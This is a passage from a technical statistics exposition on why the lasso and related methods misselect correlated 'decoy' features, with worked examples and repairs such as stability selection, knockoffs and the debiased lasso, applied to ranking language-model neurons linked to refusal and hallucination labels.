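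*The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* shows that a lasso problem has either one solution or infinitely many. All solutions at a given λ have the same fitted values and the same L1 norm, and no feature has a positive coefficient in one and a negative coefficient in another. But they can select different features. In an example with five cases and ten features, two algorithms found optimal solutions, but one gave the fourth feature a coefficient of 0.497 and the other gave it zero. The paper also describes how to use linear programming to find the smallest and largest coefficient that each feature has in any solution. If a feature has an exact duplicate, this range includes zero.

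Exact duplicates are most likely among discrete features, such as two words that occur in the same training prompts. Both words may predict the labels well in that sample, but a new prompt may contain only one of them. Solutions that were equally good in training will then give different predictions.

When features are near-duplicates, the lasso usually has a unique solution, but which feature enters first can depend on sampling noise. Suppose the outcome is A plus noise, where A and the noise each have variance 1, and B has no effect of its own but has a 0.99 correlation with A. Whichever feature is more correlated with the outcome in the sample enters the lasso first. A's average product with the outcome is 1 and B's is 0.99, so the true gap is only 0.01. Sampling noise in this gap has a standard deviation of √(2(1 − 0.99)/n), or about 0.014 for 100 cases. B therefore enters first in about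 24 per cent of samples of that size, but in only about 1 per cent of samples of 1,000.

More data can separate near-duplicate features if one of them is the real cause. If both are equally good proxies for an unmeasured cause, no amount of data will favour one over the other. Resampling doesn't help either. *A Stable Lasso* (Nouraie, Zhu and Muller, 2025) points out that the selections are split between the two features. The elastic net, which also penalises squared coefficients, favours dividing the weight equally between them.

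### A decoy that enters first

In the three-feature example by Meinshausen, Rocha and Yu, both methods go wrong when the correlation exceeds 0.5. At 0.6, one can work out the whole path by hand.

Three features each have mean zero and variance 1. Features 1 and 2 are uncorrelated, and the outcome is y = x₁ + x₂, without noise. Feature 3, the decoy, has a correlation of 0.6 with each of the two real features. The number of cases is unlimited, so sample averages equal their true values. The lasso minimises half the mean squared error plus λ‖β‖₁. A feature's residual correlation is the average of its product with the residual.

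The outcome's average product with each real feature is 1, compared with 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for the decoy. The decoy is the best single predictor because it alone explains 72 per cent of the outcome's variance, while each real feature explains 50 per cent.

The decoy therefore enters the lasso alone at λ = 1.2. A selected feature's residual correlation must equal λ, so the decoy's coefficient d satisfies 1.2 − d = λ. Each real feature's residual correlation is 1 − 0.6d, which equals 0.28 + 0.6λ. The real features enter when λ falls to that value, at λ = 0.28/0.4 = 0.7. By then the decoy's coefficient is 0.5.

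Below 0.7, all three features have a residual correlation of λ. The real features have the same coefficient, b, because the problem treats them alike:

1 − b − 0.6d = λ

1.2 − 1.2b − d = λ

The solution is b = 1 − 10λ/7 and d = 5λ/7. All three coefficients equal 1/3 at λ = 7/15, or about 0.47. The decoy has the largest coefficient at every higher λ at which any feature is selected. As λ decreases, the decoy's coefficient reaches zero only at λ = 0.

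The Dantzig selector starts in the same way, with d = 1.2 − λ. Below λ = 0.7, this formula would leave the residual correlations of the real features above the tolerance. The selector could lower them by giving the real features nonzero coefficients, but raising d adds less to the L1 norm. Raising d by 1 lowers both residual correlations by 0.6 and adds 1 to the norm. To get the same reduction from the real features, the selector would have to raise each of their coefficients by 0.6, which adds 1.2.

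The selector therefore keeps only the decoy, with d = (1 − λ)/0.6. As λ falls, d grows and the decoy's own residual correlation, 1.2 − d, drops below zero. It reaches −λ, the lowest value the constraint allows, at λ = 0.175, where d = 1.375. The real features enter only below that λ, with b = 1 − 40λ/7 and d = 55λ/7. The decoy still has the largest coefficient until λ falls to 7/95, or about 0.074.

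| λ | Lasso: each real feature | Lasso: decoy | Dantzig: each real feature | Dantzig: decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0 | 1.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At λ = 0.3, the lasso ranks the two real features above the decoy, while the Dantzig selector selects only the decoy. Refitting by least squares would fully correct the lasso's result, because all three features are in the model and their unpenalised coefficients are 1, 1 and 0. It would not correct the Dantzig selector's result, because a refit on the decoy alone gives it a coefficient of 1.2.

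### The irrepresentable condition

The lasso selects the decoy because it shrinks the real coefficients. Suppose it had selected only features 1 and 2. Shrinkage would leave some of each in the residual, giving each a residual correlation of λ. The decoy equals 0.6x₁ + 0.6x₂ plus a part uncorrelated with both real features and therefore with the residual, so its residual correlation would be 0.6λ + 0.6λ = 1.2λ. But in a lasso solution, no feature can have a residual correlation above λ, so the correct pair alone is not a solution at any positive λ. In *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, Zhao and Yu (2006) describe the lasso as picking up irrelevant features to compensate for shrinking the relevant ones too much.

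The same reasoning gives the general condition. Take an irrelevant feature and regress it on all q relevant ones, which gives coefficients θ₁, …, θ_q. Let s_j be +1 if relevant feature j has a positive effect on the outcome and −1 if it has a negative effect. The irrepresentable condition requires

|s₁θ₁ + s₂θ₂ + … + s_qθ_q| < 1

for every irrelevant feature. In matrix form, every entry of |C₂₁C₁₁⁻¹ sign(β₁)| must be below 1. Here C₁₁ holds the correlations among the relevant features, C₂₁ holds those between irrelevant and relevant ones, and β₁ holds the true coefficients of the relevant features. In the decoy example the sum is 1.2, so the condition fails.

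Zhao and Yu proved that the condition is almost necessary and sufficient for the lasso to select exactly the relevant features and give each the correct sign. If the sum stays below 1 by some fixed margin for every irrelevant feature, the chance of success approaches 1 as the number of cases grows, for a suitable choice of λ. If the sum is 1 or more for some irrelevant feature, the chance does not approach 1, even with the best λ for each sample, chosen after seeing the data. These results assume a fixed number of features. When the number of features grows with the number of cases, the condition with a margin is still sufficient under further assumptions, but Zhao and Yu found it difficult to show that it is necessary.

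The condition protects only against selecting irrelevant features. *Constraints and Conditions* (2016) notes that selecting every relevant feature also requires the real effects to exceed a minimum size.

### Reversing one effect

Now suppose that feature 2 lowers the outcome, so that y = x₁ − x₂, while the features stay the same. The sum in the condition becomes 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The decoy's average product with the outcome is also zero, because its resemblances to features 1 and 2 cancel out. Both real features enter the lasso at λ = 1, with coefficients 1 − λ and −(1 − λ), and the decoy's residual correlation is zero along the whole path. The Dantzig selector gives the same answer.

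Zhao and Yu ran a noisy version of this comparison with 1,000 cases. An irrelevant third feature had a correlation of 2/3 with each of two independent features. When the independent features had true coefficients of 2 and 3, the irrelevant feature entered the model first and its coefficient never returned to zero. When the true coefficients were −2 and 3, the lasso selected the correct pair at a suitable λ.

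To tell whether a ranking is safe, one therefore needs to know the direction of the real effects as well as the correlations among the features. Reversing the sign of feature 2 in the dataset would not help, because it would reverse both the feature's effect and its correlation with the decoy.

Decoys are most dangerous when they correlate positively with several features that all push the outcome the same way. Signs of a harmful prompt may well fit this pattern if each makes a "harmful" label more likely and a broad feature, such as one for violent language, tends to be active alongside each of them.

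### How often the condition holds

A high correlation does not always violate the condition. If the two real features in the first example have correlation ρ with each other, the sum becomes 1.2/(1 + ρ), which is below 1 when ρ exceeds 0.2. The decoy's resemblance to both real features gives it less of an advantage when those features overlap more.

If every pair of features has the same positive correlation r, the sum is qr/(1 + (q − 1)r), which is always below 1. Fan, Ke and Wang (2016) simulated this setting in *Factor-Adjusted Regularized Model Selection*, with 100 cases and 200 features, ten of which were relevant. Although the true correlations satisfied the condition, as r rose the lasso selected more features, picked up irrelevant ones earlier, and recovered the correct set of features less often.

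This happens because, with ten relevant features, the formula gives a sum of 0.91 at r = 0.5 and 0.99 at r = 0.9. Both are so close to the limit of 1 that chance correlations in a sample of 100 can easily push the sum over it. More data would help in this setting, because the sample correlations would approach values that satisfy the condition.

Zhao and Yu also show that, whatever the signs of the effects, the condition holds if every correlation is smaller in size than 1/(2q − 1) by some fixed proportion, where q is the number of relevant features. The limit is 1/3 for two relevant features and about 0.06 for nine. Some sets of features with larger correlations also meet the condition, but the limit can't be raised in general because some sets with correlations at the limit fail.

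Zhao and Yu tested how often the condition holds in less tidy cases by drawing 1,000 random correlation matrices for each setting, assuming that all the real effects were positive. With 32 features, four of them relevant, 83 per cent of the matrices satisfied the condition. With 256 features, 32 of them relevant, only 19.5 per cent did, even though a typical correlation between two features there is about 0.06. With 64 relevant features out of 256, none did. Many small resemblances can add up to more than 1, which is why *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009) warns that the condition can become restrictive when there are many features.

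Random matrices are only a rough guide to a neural network, whose correlations have to be measured. Even when these are known, nobody can check the condition directly, because it depends on which features are relevant, which is what the lasso is supposed to determine.

A partial check after the fit is to regress each selected feature on the other selected ones, multiply each coefficient by the sign the lasso gave that other feature, and sum the results. If the sum exceeds 1 in absolute value, the lasso could have selected the feature even if it were irrelevant, so its selection is weak evidence that it matters. In the decoy example at λ = 0.3, the sum is 1.2 for the decoy but only about 0.4 for each real feature. The check is informative there because the real features were also selected. At λ = 1, the lasso selects only the decoy, so there is nothing to compare it with.

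### Why more data does not remove a decoy

The irrepresentable condition doesn't depend on λ or the number of cases. With more data, one can use a smaller λ without admitting as much noise, which shrinks the decoy's lasso coefficient, 5λ/7, but not to zero. More data also makes the estimate of the 0.6 correlation more precise, which only confirms that the condition fails.

In a noisy sample, the lasso may still select the correct pair by luck. For this to happen, the noise must be negatively correlated with the part of the decoy that the real features don't explain, and strongly enough to lower the decoy's residual correlation from 1.2λ to λ or below. Noise is as likely to raise this correlation as to lower it, so at most about half of all samples have any λ that selects the correct pair, whatever the sample size. Someone with a single sample cannot tell whether it is one of these.

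Another of Zhao and Yu's experiments showed this limit with many irrelevant features at once. They drew 100 datasets of 100 cases and 32 features, five of them relevant, and generated outcomes with little noise 1,000 times for each dataset. A run counted as a success if the lasso selected exactly the relevant features, with the right signs, for at least one value of λ. The success rate was close to 100 per cent for datasets in which the largest sum was well below 1 (under 0.8), but the lasso rarely succeeded when the sum was above 1.3. The condition failed in 67 of the 100 datasets.

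Resampling would not expose the decoy either. In a large dataset, the decoy reliably correlates more strongly with the outcome than either real feature does, so it would enter the model first in almost every resample.

### Why prediction is easier than finding the support

At λ = 0.1, the lasso coefficients in the decoy example are 0.86, 0.86 and 0.07, where the true values are 1, 1 and 0. The predictions are excellent, with a mean squared error of 0.021, about 1 per cent of the outcome's variance, and the coefficients are fairly accurate. The support is still wrong because it includes every feature with a nonzero coefficient, so it includes the third feature despite its coefficient of only 0.07.

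Predictions are good as long as the weighted sum is right, and very different coefficients can produce the same sum. Exact duplicate features don't harm the fitted values, but they leave the individual coefficients undetermined. Candès and Tao therefore treat estimating the coefficients and estimating the predictions as two very different problems.

Estimating coefficients accurately requires more than predicting accurately, because different sets of coefficients must give noticeably different predictions. Finding the correct support, the set of features with nonzero coefficients, requires still more, because every irrelevant feature must get a coefficient of exactly zero. Duplicate features are enough to prevent accurate coefficients. A decoy, an irrelevant feature correlated with relevant ones, may leave the coefficients nearly right and make only the support wrong.

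*Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data* (Meinshausen and Yu, 2009) shows that the lasso can estimate coefficients well even when the irrepresentable condition fails. The result requires, roughly, that no small group of features is too close to redundant. The coefficient error then shrinks to zero as data accumulate, if the number of relevant features grows slowly enough. With high probability, the lasso selects all the features with large effects, along with some irrelevant ones that have very small coefficients.

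Discarding the features with small coefficients can correct the selection, but only when there is enough data to justify a low λ. Meinshausen and Yu proved that a suitable cut-off recovers the correct set of features if the real effects are large enough. In the decoy example, a cut-off of 0.5 selects the correct features at λ = 0.1. At λ = 0.6, however, the decoy's coefficient is 0.43 and those of the real features are 0.14, so any cut-off that removes the decoy also removes both real features.

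Choosing λ for the best predictions tends to let in irrelevant features. James and Radchenko's simulations showed this, and *Least angle and $\ell_1$ penalized regression* (2008), a review, also notes it. More data does not fix the problem, even if the features are uncorrelated. Zhao and Yu cite a result showing that, in that case, the λ that gives the most accurate coefficients does not reliably select the right features.

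### What the weaker conditions promise

The error bounds for the lasso and the Dantzig selector rest on conditions of this weaker kind. Bickel and colleagues use the restricted eigenvalue condition. Let e be the list of errors in the estimated coefficients, and let e_R be the part that belongs to the relevant features. The condition says that for some κ > 0,

‖Xe‖ ≥ κ√n · ‖e_R‖

for every e whose L1 norm on the irrelevant features is at most c times its L1 norm on the relevant ones. The constant c is 1 for the Dantzig selector and 3 for the lasso, because their errors have this form with high probability. In other words, a large error in the relevant coefficients must produce a noticeable error in the predictions.

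When the condition holds, the total squared prediction error is at most a constant times σ²S log p/κ², for S relevant features out of p. The bound on the coefficient error also has κ² in the denominator. Exact duplicates violate the condition, since raising one coefficient and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change any prediction. Near-duplicates weaken the guarantee. A correlation of 0.99 between two features reduces κ² to 0.02 or less, which makes both bounds at least 50 times larger than with uncorrelated features.

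The decoy example satisfies the restricted eigenvalue condition, with κ² of at least 0.15. The error bounds therefore apply to it, even though neither the lasso nor the Dantzig selector finds the correct support at any positive λ.

Candès and Tao's own bound has a stricter requirement, that small groups of columns be nearly perpendicular to one another (δ + θ < 1). They call this the uniform uncertainty principle. Meinshausen and Yu point out that with two or more relevant features, it requires every pairwise correlation to be below 1/3. This rules out the decoy with a correlation of 0.6, but it doesn't rule out all decoys.

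Suppose 25 uncorrelated features each have an effect of 1 on the outcome, and a decoy has a correlation of 0.044 with each. All other features are irrelevant and uncorrelated with everything else. For S = 25, δ and θ are both 0.22, so their sum is 0.44 and the principle holds. But the sum in the irrepresentable condition is 25 × 0.044 = 1.1.

The decoy's average product with the outcome is also 1.1, compared with 1 for each real feature, so without noise it enters both the lasso and the Dantzig selector before any of the 25 real features. Its lasso coefficient never exceeds about 0.105, and the real features' coefficients are larger once λ falls below about 0.9. Ranking features by order of entry would therefore put the decoy first, while ranking them by coefficient size at a low λ would put it below all 25 real features.

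## Resampling, grouping and error control as repairs

Statisticians have devised many repairs for the lasso's trouble with correlated features. Some refit the lasso on many subsets of the data, while others change the features, the penalty or the selection rule. They differ most in whether the final list is evidence about single features or only about groups of similar ones.

### How stability selection works

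Stability selection refits a model on random halves of the data and keeps the features that recur. Meinshausen and Bühlmann introduced it in *Stability Selection*. With the lasso, the steps are:

1. Draw a random half of the cases, without replacement.
2. Fit the lasso to that half at each penalty level in a chosen range, and record which features get nonzero coefficients.
3. Repeat this for about 100 halves.
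4. For each feature and penalty level, compute the selection frequency across the halves.
5. Keep every feature whose highest frequency over the range reaches a threshold π, usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested stability selection on 115 samples of a bacterium that makes vitamin B2, with the activity of 4,088 genes as features. They left six promising genes unchanged and shuffled the values of the other 4,082 across samples, so any shuffled gene that was selected was a known mistake. Only three of the six stood out on the ordinary lasso path. When they chose λ by cross-validation, which picks the value that best predicts held-out cases, the lasso also selected 14 shuffled genes. The first four genes that stability selection chose were all unshuffled.

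Shuffling made the test easy in one respect. It broke the correlations between the six genes and all the others, so the method could not select a shuffled gene in place of a correlated one from the six.

### The bound on false selections

Stability selection also comes with a limit on the number of mistakes. Let p be the number of features, q the average number that the lasso selects from one half over the whole range of penalties, and V the number of irrelevant features that reach the threshold. For π above 0.5, the expected value of V satisfies

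E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p)

With 1,000 features, 50 selections per half and a threshold of 0.6, the limit is 12.5 false selections. A threshold of 0.9 lowers it to about 3. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) advises setting q, the number of selections per half, high enough to leave room for all the relevant features, but a higher q also raises the limit.

The bound assumes that the lasso does no worse than random guessing and that the irrelevant features are exchangeable, meaning that swapping any of them would not change their chances of selection. Together, these assumptions imply that each irrelevant feature has at most a q/p chance of entering the fit on any one half.

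The rest of the argument is easiest to follow in a variant from *Variable selection with error control* (Shah and Samworth, 2011), which splits the data into two halves and uses both. The halves share no cases, so the chance that the lasso selects an irrelevant feature in both is at most (q/p)². Suppose a feature reaches a threshold of 0.6 over 50 such pairs, meaning that the lasso selects it in at least 60 of the 100 halves. The lasso must then select it in both halves of at least 10 pairs. In general, for a feature to reach a threshold of π, the share of pairs in which both halves select it must be at least 2π − 1. For an irrelevant feature, this share is at most (q/p)² on average, so the probability that it reaches 2π − 1 is at most (q/p)²/(2π − 1). Summing over at most p irrelevant features gives the bound.

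For the 348,160 neuron measurements in the hallucination study, with 50 selections per half and a threshold of 0.9, the formula bounds the expected number of false selections below 0.01. The bound is this low because the formula assumes that every irrelevant neuron is equally likely to be selected by mistake. In a real network, a decoy is far more likely to be selected than other irrelevant neurons. If the lasso selects a decoy first in nearly every half, the decoy will pass even a high threshold, and V will be at least 1 despite the bound.

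*Stability Selection for Structured Variable Selection* (2017) calls the assumptions unachievable in practice, but found the bound quite reliable in lasso experiments. Shah and Samworth's bound needs neither assumption, but it covers only features with a low chance of selection. In the example with 1,000 features, 50 selections and a threshold of 0.6, if "low" means no higher than average, stability selection keeps on average at most a quarter as many of these features as a single fit to half the data does. A decoy has a high chance of selection, so this bound doesn't cover it.

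Meinshausen and Bühlmann proposed the randomised lasso to deal with decoys. It varies each feature's penalty at random from one fit to the next. They proved that stability selection can then find the right features in large samples even if the irrepresentable condition fails. On the vitamin data, it ranked all six unshuffled genes above the shuffled ones. But when Nouraie and colleagues tried it for *A Stable Lasso*, on simulated data with strong correlations, redrawing the penalties for each half gave very poor results, so they used a single random draw for all halves.

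### How near-duplicates split the vote

Resampling creates a new problem when several features carry the same information. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, proved that it can rank a weak feature above much better predictors. In their example, the outcome is

y = β_Z·Z + X₃ + noise

where Z and X₃ are independent and β_Z is slightly above 1, so Z matters more than X₃. The researcher cannot observe Z but has two proxies, X₁ and X₂, each equal to Z plus a little noise of its own.

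Both proxies correlate more strongly with the outcome than X₃ does, so one of them enters the lasso first, each with a probability of about one half. As its coefficient grows, it removes Z from the residual, and the other proxy's residual correlation falls almost as fast. The residual correlation of X₃ stays the same, so X₃ enters second. If each fit keeps the first two features, each proxy's selection frequency approaches 0.5 as the data grow, and X₃'s approaches 1. Selection frequency therefore ranks the weaker feature first, and a threshold of 0.6 excludes both proxies.

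The theorem covers only the narrow case where β_Z is just above 1. If Z had a much larger effect, the second proxy could enter before X₃. Faletto and Bien's simulation uses a less finely balanced case. They drew 1,000 datasets of 200 cases and 100 features. Ten features were proxies, each correlated at 0.9 with a hidden cause whose coefficient was 1.5. Another ten were independent weak signals with coefficients from 1 down to 0.32, and the remaining 80 were noise.

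Any one proxy would have been more useful for prediction than any non-proxy feature. Yet stability selection gave the proxies lower selection frequencies than many of the weak signals, and it usually picked the weak signals in order of strength and left out every proxy. For most list lengths, its selections predicted worse than those of a single lasso fit. They were also the most consistent across datasets, because stability selection kept leaving out the proxies.

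The same could happen with neurons. Suppose ten neurons respond to dangerous subjects and one responds to requests for numbered steps. If each fit selects only one or two of the ten, the neuron for numbered steps could have the highest selection frequency, even if the danger of the subject predicts harm much better.

### Selecting groups instead of single features

Faletto and Bien sort the features into clusters and count a cluster as selected whenever the lasso selects at least one of its members. If the lasso picked exactly one of ten proxies at random in each half of the data, each proxy's selection frequency would be about 0.1, but the cluster's would be 1. The researcher can then represent the cluster by its most frequently selected member or by an average of its members. In the simulation, the single-member version predicted better than both the lasso and ordinary stability selection.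 Averaging did better still, since it cancels some of the noise in the individual proxies.

Faletto and Bien gave their method the correct clusters in these simulations, but in practice researchers usually have to estimate them. For data on 1,000 genetic markers from 1,058 plants, Faletto and Bien estimated the clusters by joining markers linked by a chain of correlations of at least 0.5. A version of their method that weights each marker by its selection frequency predicted flowering time best.

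A rule like this can merge weakly related features. In the decoy example, the decoy's correlation with each real feature is 0.6, so all three would form one cluster even though the two real features are uncorrelated. The cluster's selection frequency would not distinguish the real features from the decoy. A large cluster of irrelevant features also has more chances to have a member selected. *Stability Selection for Structured Variable Selection* notes a similar bias towards large groups in methods that penalise features by group.

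The elastic net groups similar features during fitting. Its extra penalty on squared coefficients favours splitting weight equally between identical features, because the squares of (1, 1) sum to 2 and those of (2, 0) sum to 4. Near-duplicates therefore tend to enter and leave the model together.

The drawback is that a feature's coefficient now depends on how many duplicates it has. Ten nearly identical neurons with a joint effect of 1.5 would each get a coefficient of about 0.15 and rank below a separate neuron with a coefficient of 0.5. This is the same vote-splitting problem, but in coefficients instead of frequencies. To correct for it, one has to add up the coefficients within each group.

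The elastic net doesn't reliably exclude irrelevant features either. Fan and colleagues tested it on simulated data with 500 features, with correlations modelled on stock returns. With 50 to 150 cases, neither the elastic net nor the lasso came close to selecting exactly the right features every time. Their own method came close once there were more than 100 cases. They weighted the elastic net's two penalties equally, so it might have done better with more tuning.

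Cluster stability selection and the elastic net can therefore support the claim that something shared by a group of neurons predicts the label, but they don't show which neuron in the group is responsible.

### Removing correlation before the fit

Fan and colleagues' own method, factor adjustment, assumes that a few hidden factors influence many features. In a language model, the length or language of the prompt might be such a factor. The method estimates the factors by principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the features vary most. It then subtracts the factors' contribution from every feature and runs the L1-penalised regression on the remainders, with the factors as extra, unpenalised predictors. Each remainder has the same true coefficient as the original feature, so selecting the remainder means selecting the feature.

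They tested it with logistic regression on 200 cases and 300 features, of which three were relevant, and repeated each setting 100 times.

| Correlations among features | Exact set found: factor-adjusted | Exact set found: lasso | Average list length: factor-adjusted | Average list length: lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three common factors | 94% | 7% | 3.1 | 12.6 |
| 0.8 between every pair | 93% | 7% | 3.1 | 9.9 |
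| None | 97% | 95% | 3.0 | 3.1 |

This is strong evidence that the method works for yes-or-no outcomes when its assumption holds. But both correlated settings fit that assumption, because a single common factor produces equal correlations between all pairs. Two neurons that duplicate only each other do not create a common factor, and they would still be near-duplicates after the adjustment.

Nouraie, Smith and Muller (2025), in *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation*, instead remove all correlation between the features. They put the features in order, keep the first, and replace each later one with the part that the earlier ones cannot predict, rescaled to a common length. They then run stability selection on the resulting features.

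The order of the features determines which ones get the largest coefficients. In the decoy example, if the two real features come first, their unpenalised coefficients are both 1, and the coefficient for what remains of the decoy is 0. If the decoy comes first, its coefficient is 1.2, and those for the replacements for the real features are 0.35 and 0.66. Ordering the features by their correlation with the outcome would put the decoy first.

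To avoid this, the method orders features by a form of ridge regression, which uses all of them at once. The irrepresentable condition then holds if no feature is an exact combination of others and every relevant feature comes before the irrelevant ones correlated with it. The second requirement means that the ordering step must already largely separate relevant features from irrelevant ones. The result is also harder to interpret, because a selected replacement represents only what a neuron adds to those before it in the order.

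### Changing the penalty or the search

In *A Stable Lasso*, Nouraie and colleagues keep the original features and use a similar ranking to set their penalties. They multiply the penalty on the feature ranked r by 1 − 1/r, so the top feature has no penalty, the second has half the usual penalty, and the tenth has 90 per cent of it. When two features are near-duplicates, the better-ranked one has an advantage in every fit.

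In simulations with 100 cases and 1,000 features, many of them highly correlated, the Stable Lasso identified the relevant features more accurately than the lasso and gave more consistent lists. On data from 60 mice with 22,575 gene measurements, the highest stability score was 0.054 for the lasso and 0.85 for the Stable Lasso. A score of 1 means that every half of the data gives the same list, and random selection scores about 0.

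Part of this gain comes from the test's design, because Nouraie and colleagues computed the ranking once, from all the data, and used it for every half. Since the top-ranked feature has no penalty, it will get a nonzero coefficient in practically every half, whether or not it is relevant. They acknowledge that poor weights can make irrelevant features look stable. In their main simulation, the most stable method was a version of the adaptive lasso, which sets its penalties from an earlier lasso fit, but its selections were very inaccurate. A fairer test of stability would recompute the ranking within each half.

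Best-subset selection drops the L1 penalty and finds the k features that best fit the outcome. This removes the shrinkage that makes the lasso add a decoy to the right features. With k = 2 in the decoy example, the two real features explain all of the variance, while the decoy and one real feature explain only 78 per cent. With k = 1, the method still chooses the decoy, so a list that is too short can be wrong.

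There are about 10²³ ways to choose ten features out of 1,000, which is too many to check one by one. In *Parsimonious Subset Selection for Generalized Linear Models with Biomedical Applications*, Mathur, Liquet and colleagues (2026) instead give each feature a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to k, the number of features to select. They then gradually change the objective so that the weights move towards 0 or 1. The search may end at a set that is good but not the best.

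They compared this method with the lasso and two related methods on yes-or-no outcomes, using 200 cases and either 30 or 1,000 features, ten of them relevant. Their method identified the relevant features most accurately in both settings, and its advantage grew as the correlations increased. With 1,000 features, it took under five seconds to fit lists of every length from 1 to 20. They also applied it to 158,210 genetic markers in rice, so a search over hundreds of thousands of neurons may be feasible.

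The researchers made selection easier by using 10,000 extra labelled cases to choose the length of the list. They also tested correlations between neighbouring features only up to 0.6. Given two near-duplicate features, best-subset selection would keep whichever happened to fit the sample slightly better, so the choice could still be arbitrary.

*Nonlinear Boosting with Multiple Testing in High-Dimensional Generalised Linear Models* (Grivas, Kapetanios and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that selects features one at a time. At each stage, it adds each remaining feature separately to the current model and divides the feature's coefficient by its standard error. It keeps the feature with the largest ratio if that ratio exceeds a threshold that allows for the number of tests, and stops when none does. In an application to US inflation, the lasso used about ten times as many predictors as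 this method and forecast less well on new data.

They proved that, for yes-or-no outcomes, the probability that the procedure finds exactly the relevant features approaches 1 as the data grow. The proof assumes that at every stage the remaining relevant features are stronger than all the irrelevant ones, given the features already in the model. A decoy that is the best single predictor breaks this assumption at the first stage. The procedure would add it first and has no step for removing it later.

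### Testing individual features

The debiased lasso and knockoffs are designed for claims about individual features. The debiased lasso starts from an ordinary lasso fit and corrects each coefficient for shrinkage. To correct feature j, one regresses it on all the other features and keeps the residual z_j, the part that they cannot predict. When there are many features, this regression is usually a lasso too. The corrected coefficient is

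b_j = β̂_j + z_jᵀ(y − Xβ̂) / (z_jᵀX_j)

In the decoy example at λ = 0.3, the decoy's lasso coefficient is 0.21. Its z is x₃ − 0.6x₁ − 0.6x₂. The average product of z with the lasso residual is 0.3 − 0.36 = −0.06, and its average product with the decoy is 0.28. The correction is therefore −0.06/0.28 = −0.21, which brings the decoy's coefficient to zero. The same formula raises both real coefficients from 0.57 to 1.

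If few features are relevant and there are enough cases, the corrected coefficient is approximately normally distributed around the true value, so one can compute a confidence interval for a single feature. An ordinary lasso fit doesn't provide one.

The corrected coefficients are no longer sparse, so any shortlist has to come from statistical tests. With 348,160 neurons, about 17,000 of the 95 per cent intervals would exclude zero by chance even if no neuron mattered, so the tests need a much stricter threshold. Near-duplicates get wide intervals, which at least show that the data cannot separate them. If two features have a correlation of 0.99, each z contains only 2 per cent of its feature's variance, and the interval is about seven times as wide as for uncorrelated features.

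Knockoffs are synthetic copies of the features, which researchers generate without using the labels. Each copy has the same correlations with the other features as its original, but it carries no further information about the outcome. The lasso then runs on originals and copies together, and each feature gets the score

W_j = |coefficient of the original| − |coefficient of its copy|

If a feature is irrelevant given the others, its score is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of scores at or below −t therefore gives an estimate of how many irrelevant features score t or more. To limit the expected share of false selections to 10 per cent, one takes the smallest t for which

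(1 + number of scores ≤ −t) / (number of scores ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

and selects the features with scores of at least t.

Unlike plain resampling, knockoffs can deal with decoys. In the decoy example, the decoy's knockoff copy also has a correlation of 0.6 with each real feature, so it is as likely as the decoy to get the larger coefficient. The guarantee holds for yes-or-no outcomes even if the logistic model is wrong, but it requires an accurate model of how the features vary together. Researchers can improve that model by recording activations on any number of unlabelled prompts.

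The guarantee applies to the list as a whole, so it doesn't show which selections are false. Because the numerator is at least 1, a list with a 10 per cent limit must contain at least ten features or none. It could not contain exactly nine, the number of hallucination neurons that Cavus and colleagues obtained.

Near-duplicates are again a problem. If two features have a correlation of 0.99, each copy must have a correlation of at least 0.96 with its original. The lasso can then hardly distinguish a copy from its original, so the method will often select neither feature. Researchers can copy whole groups of features instead, which gives more power but supports claims only about a group, not about the individual features in it.

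### Why a relevant feature need not be a cause

All these methods use activations and labels recorded without changing anything inside the network. For the debiased lasso and knockoffs, a feature is relevant if it helps predict the label once all the other measured features are known. This definition can include features that don't affect the model's decision and exclude features that do.

Suppose neuron A in an early layer affects refusal only by driving neuron B in a later layer, which makes the model refuse. Once B is in the regression, A adds nothing to the prediction. A perfect selection method would therefore leave A out, even though switching A off would change how often the model refuses.

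Conversely, a perfect method would select a neuron that only shares an unmeasured cause with the refusal, even though switching the neuron off would not affect the refusal. More data or a stricter limit on false selections would not change either result, because both are correct about prediction.

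## What a nonlinear link function does to the ranking

Most of the guarantees so far apply when the outcome is a weighted sum of features plus noise. With a yes-or-no label, a link function relates the sum to the probability of a yes. The logistic curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends, so the same change in the sum can change that probability a lot for one prompt and hardly at all for another.

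### Why borderline cases count most

Suppose that the logistic model is correct. If case i has a probability pᵢ of a yes, the slope of the logistic curve at that point is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). If the coefficient of feature k rises by a small amount ε, pᵢ rises by about pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)x_ik·ε. The score of feature j, which is the sum of x_ij(yᵢ − pᵢ) over all cases, therefore falls by

ε · Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) x_ij x_ik

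Linear regression uses the same sum without the weights. The Fisher information matrix, Q, contains the weighted sums for all pairs of features, divided by the number of cases.

The weight p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5, 0.09 at 0.9, and about 0.01 at 0.99, so about 25 cases at 0.99 count as much as one at 0.5. If a dataset consists mostly of blatant requests for weapons and innocent questions, the few ambiguous prompts can largely determine which features the fit treats as interchangeable.

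The irrepresentable condition has the same form but uses Q instead of the ordinary correlations. To check it for an irrelevant feature, one regresses that feature on the relevant ones, weighting each case by p(1 − p), where p is computed from the true coefficients. The signed sum of the regression coefficients must still be below 1 in absolute value.

The weights often make no difference. They depend only on the relevant features, so if the irrelevant feature's average value is a linear function of the relevant ones, the weighted and unweighted regressions give the same coefficients. Jointly Gaussian features have this property. Features that saturate or switch on and off may lack it, and then the weights can reverse the result.

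Suppose feature A grades how dangerous a prompt is and takes the values −3, −1, 1 and 3 equally often. Feature B gives only the sign of A, coded as −2.24 or 2.24 so that it has the same variance as A. The log-odds of the label "harmful" are 2A, so B has no effect of its own.

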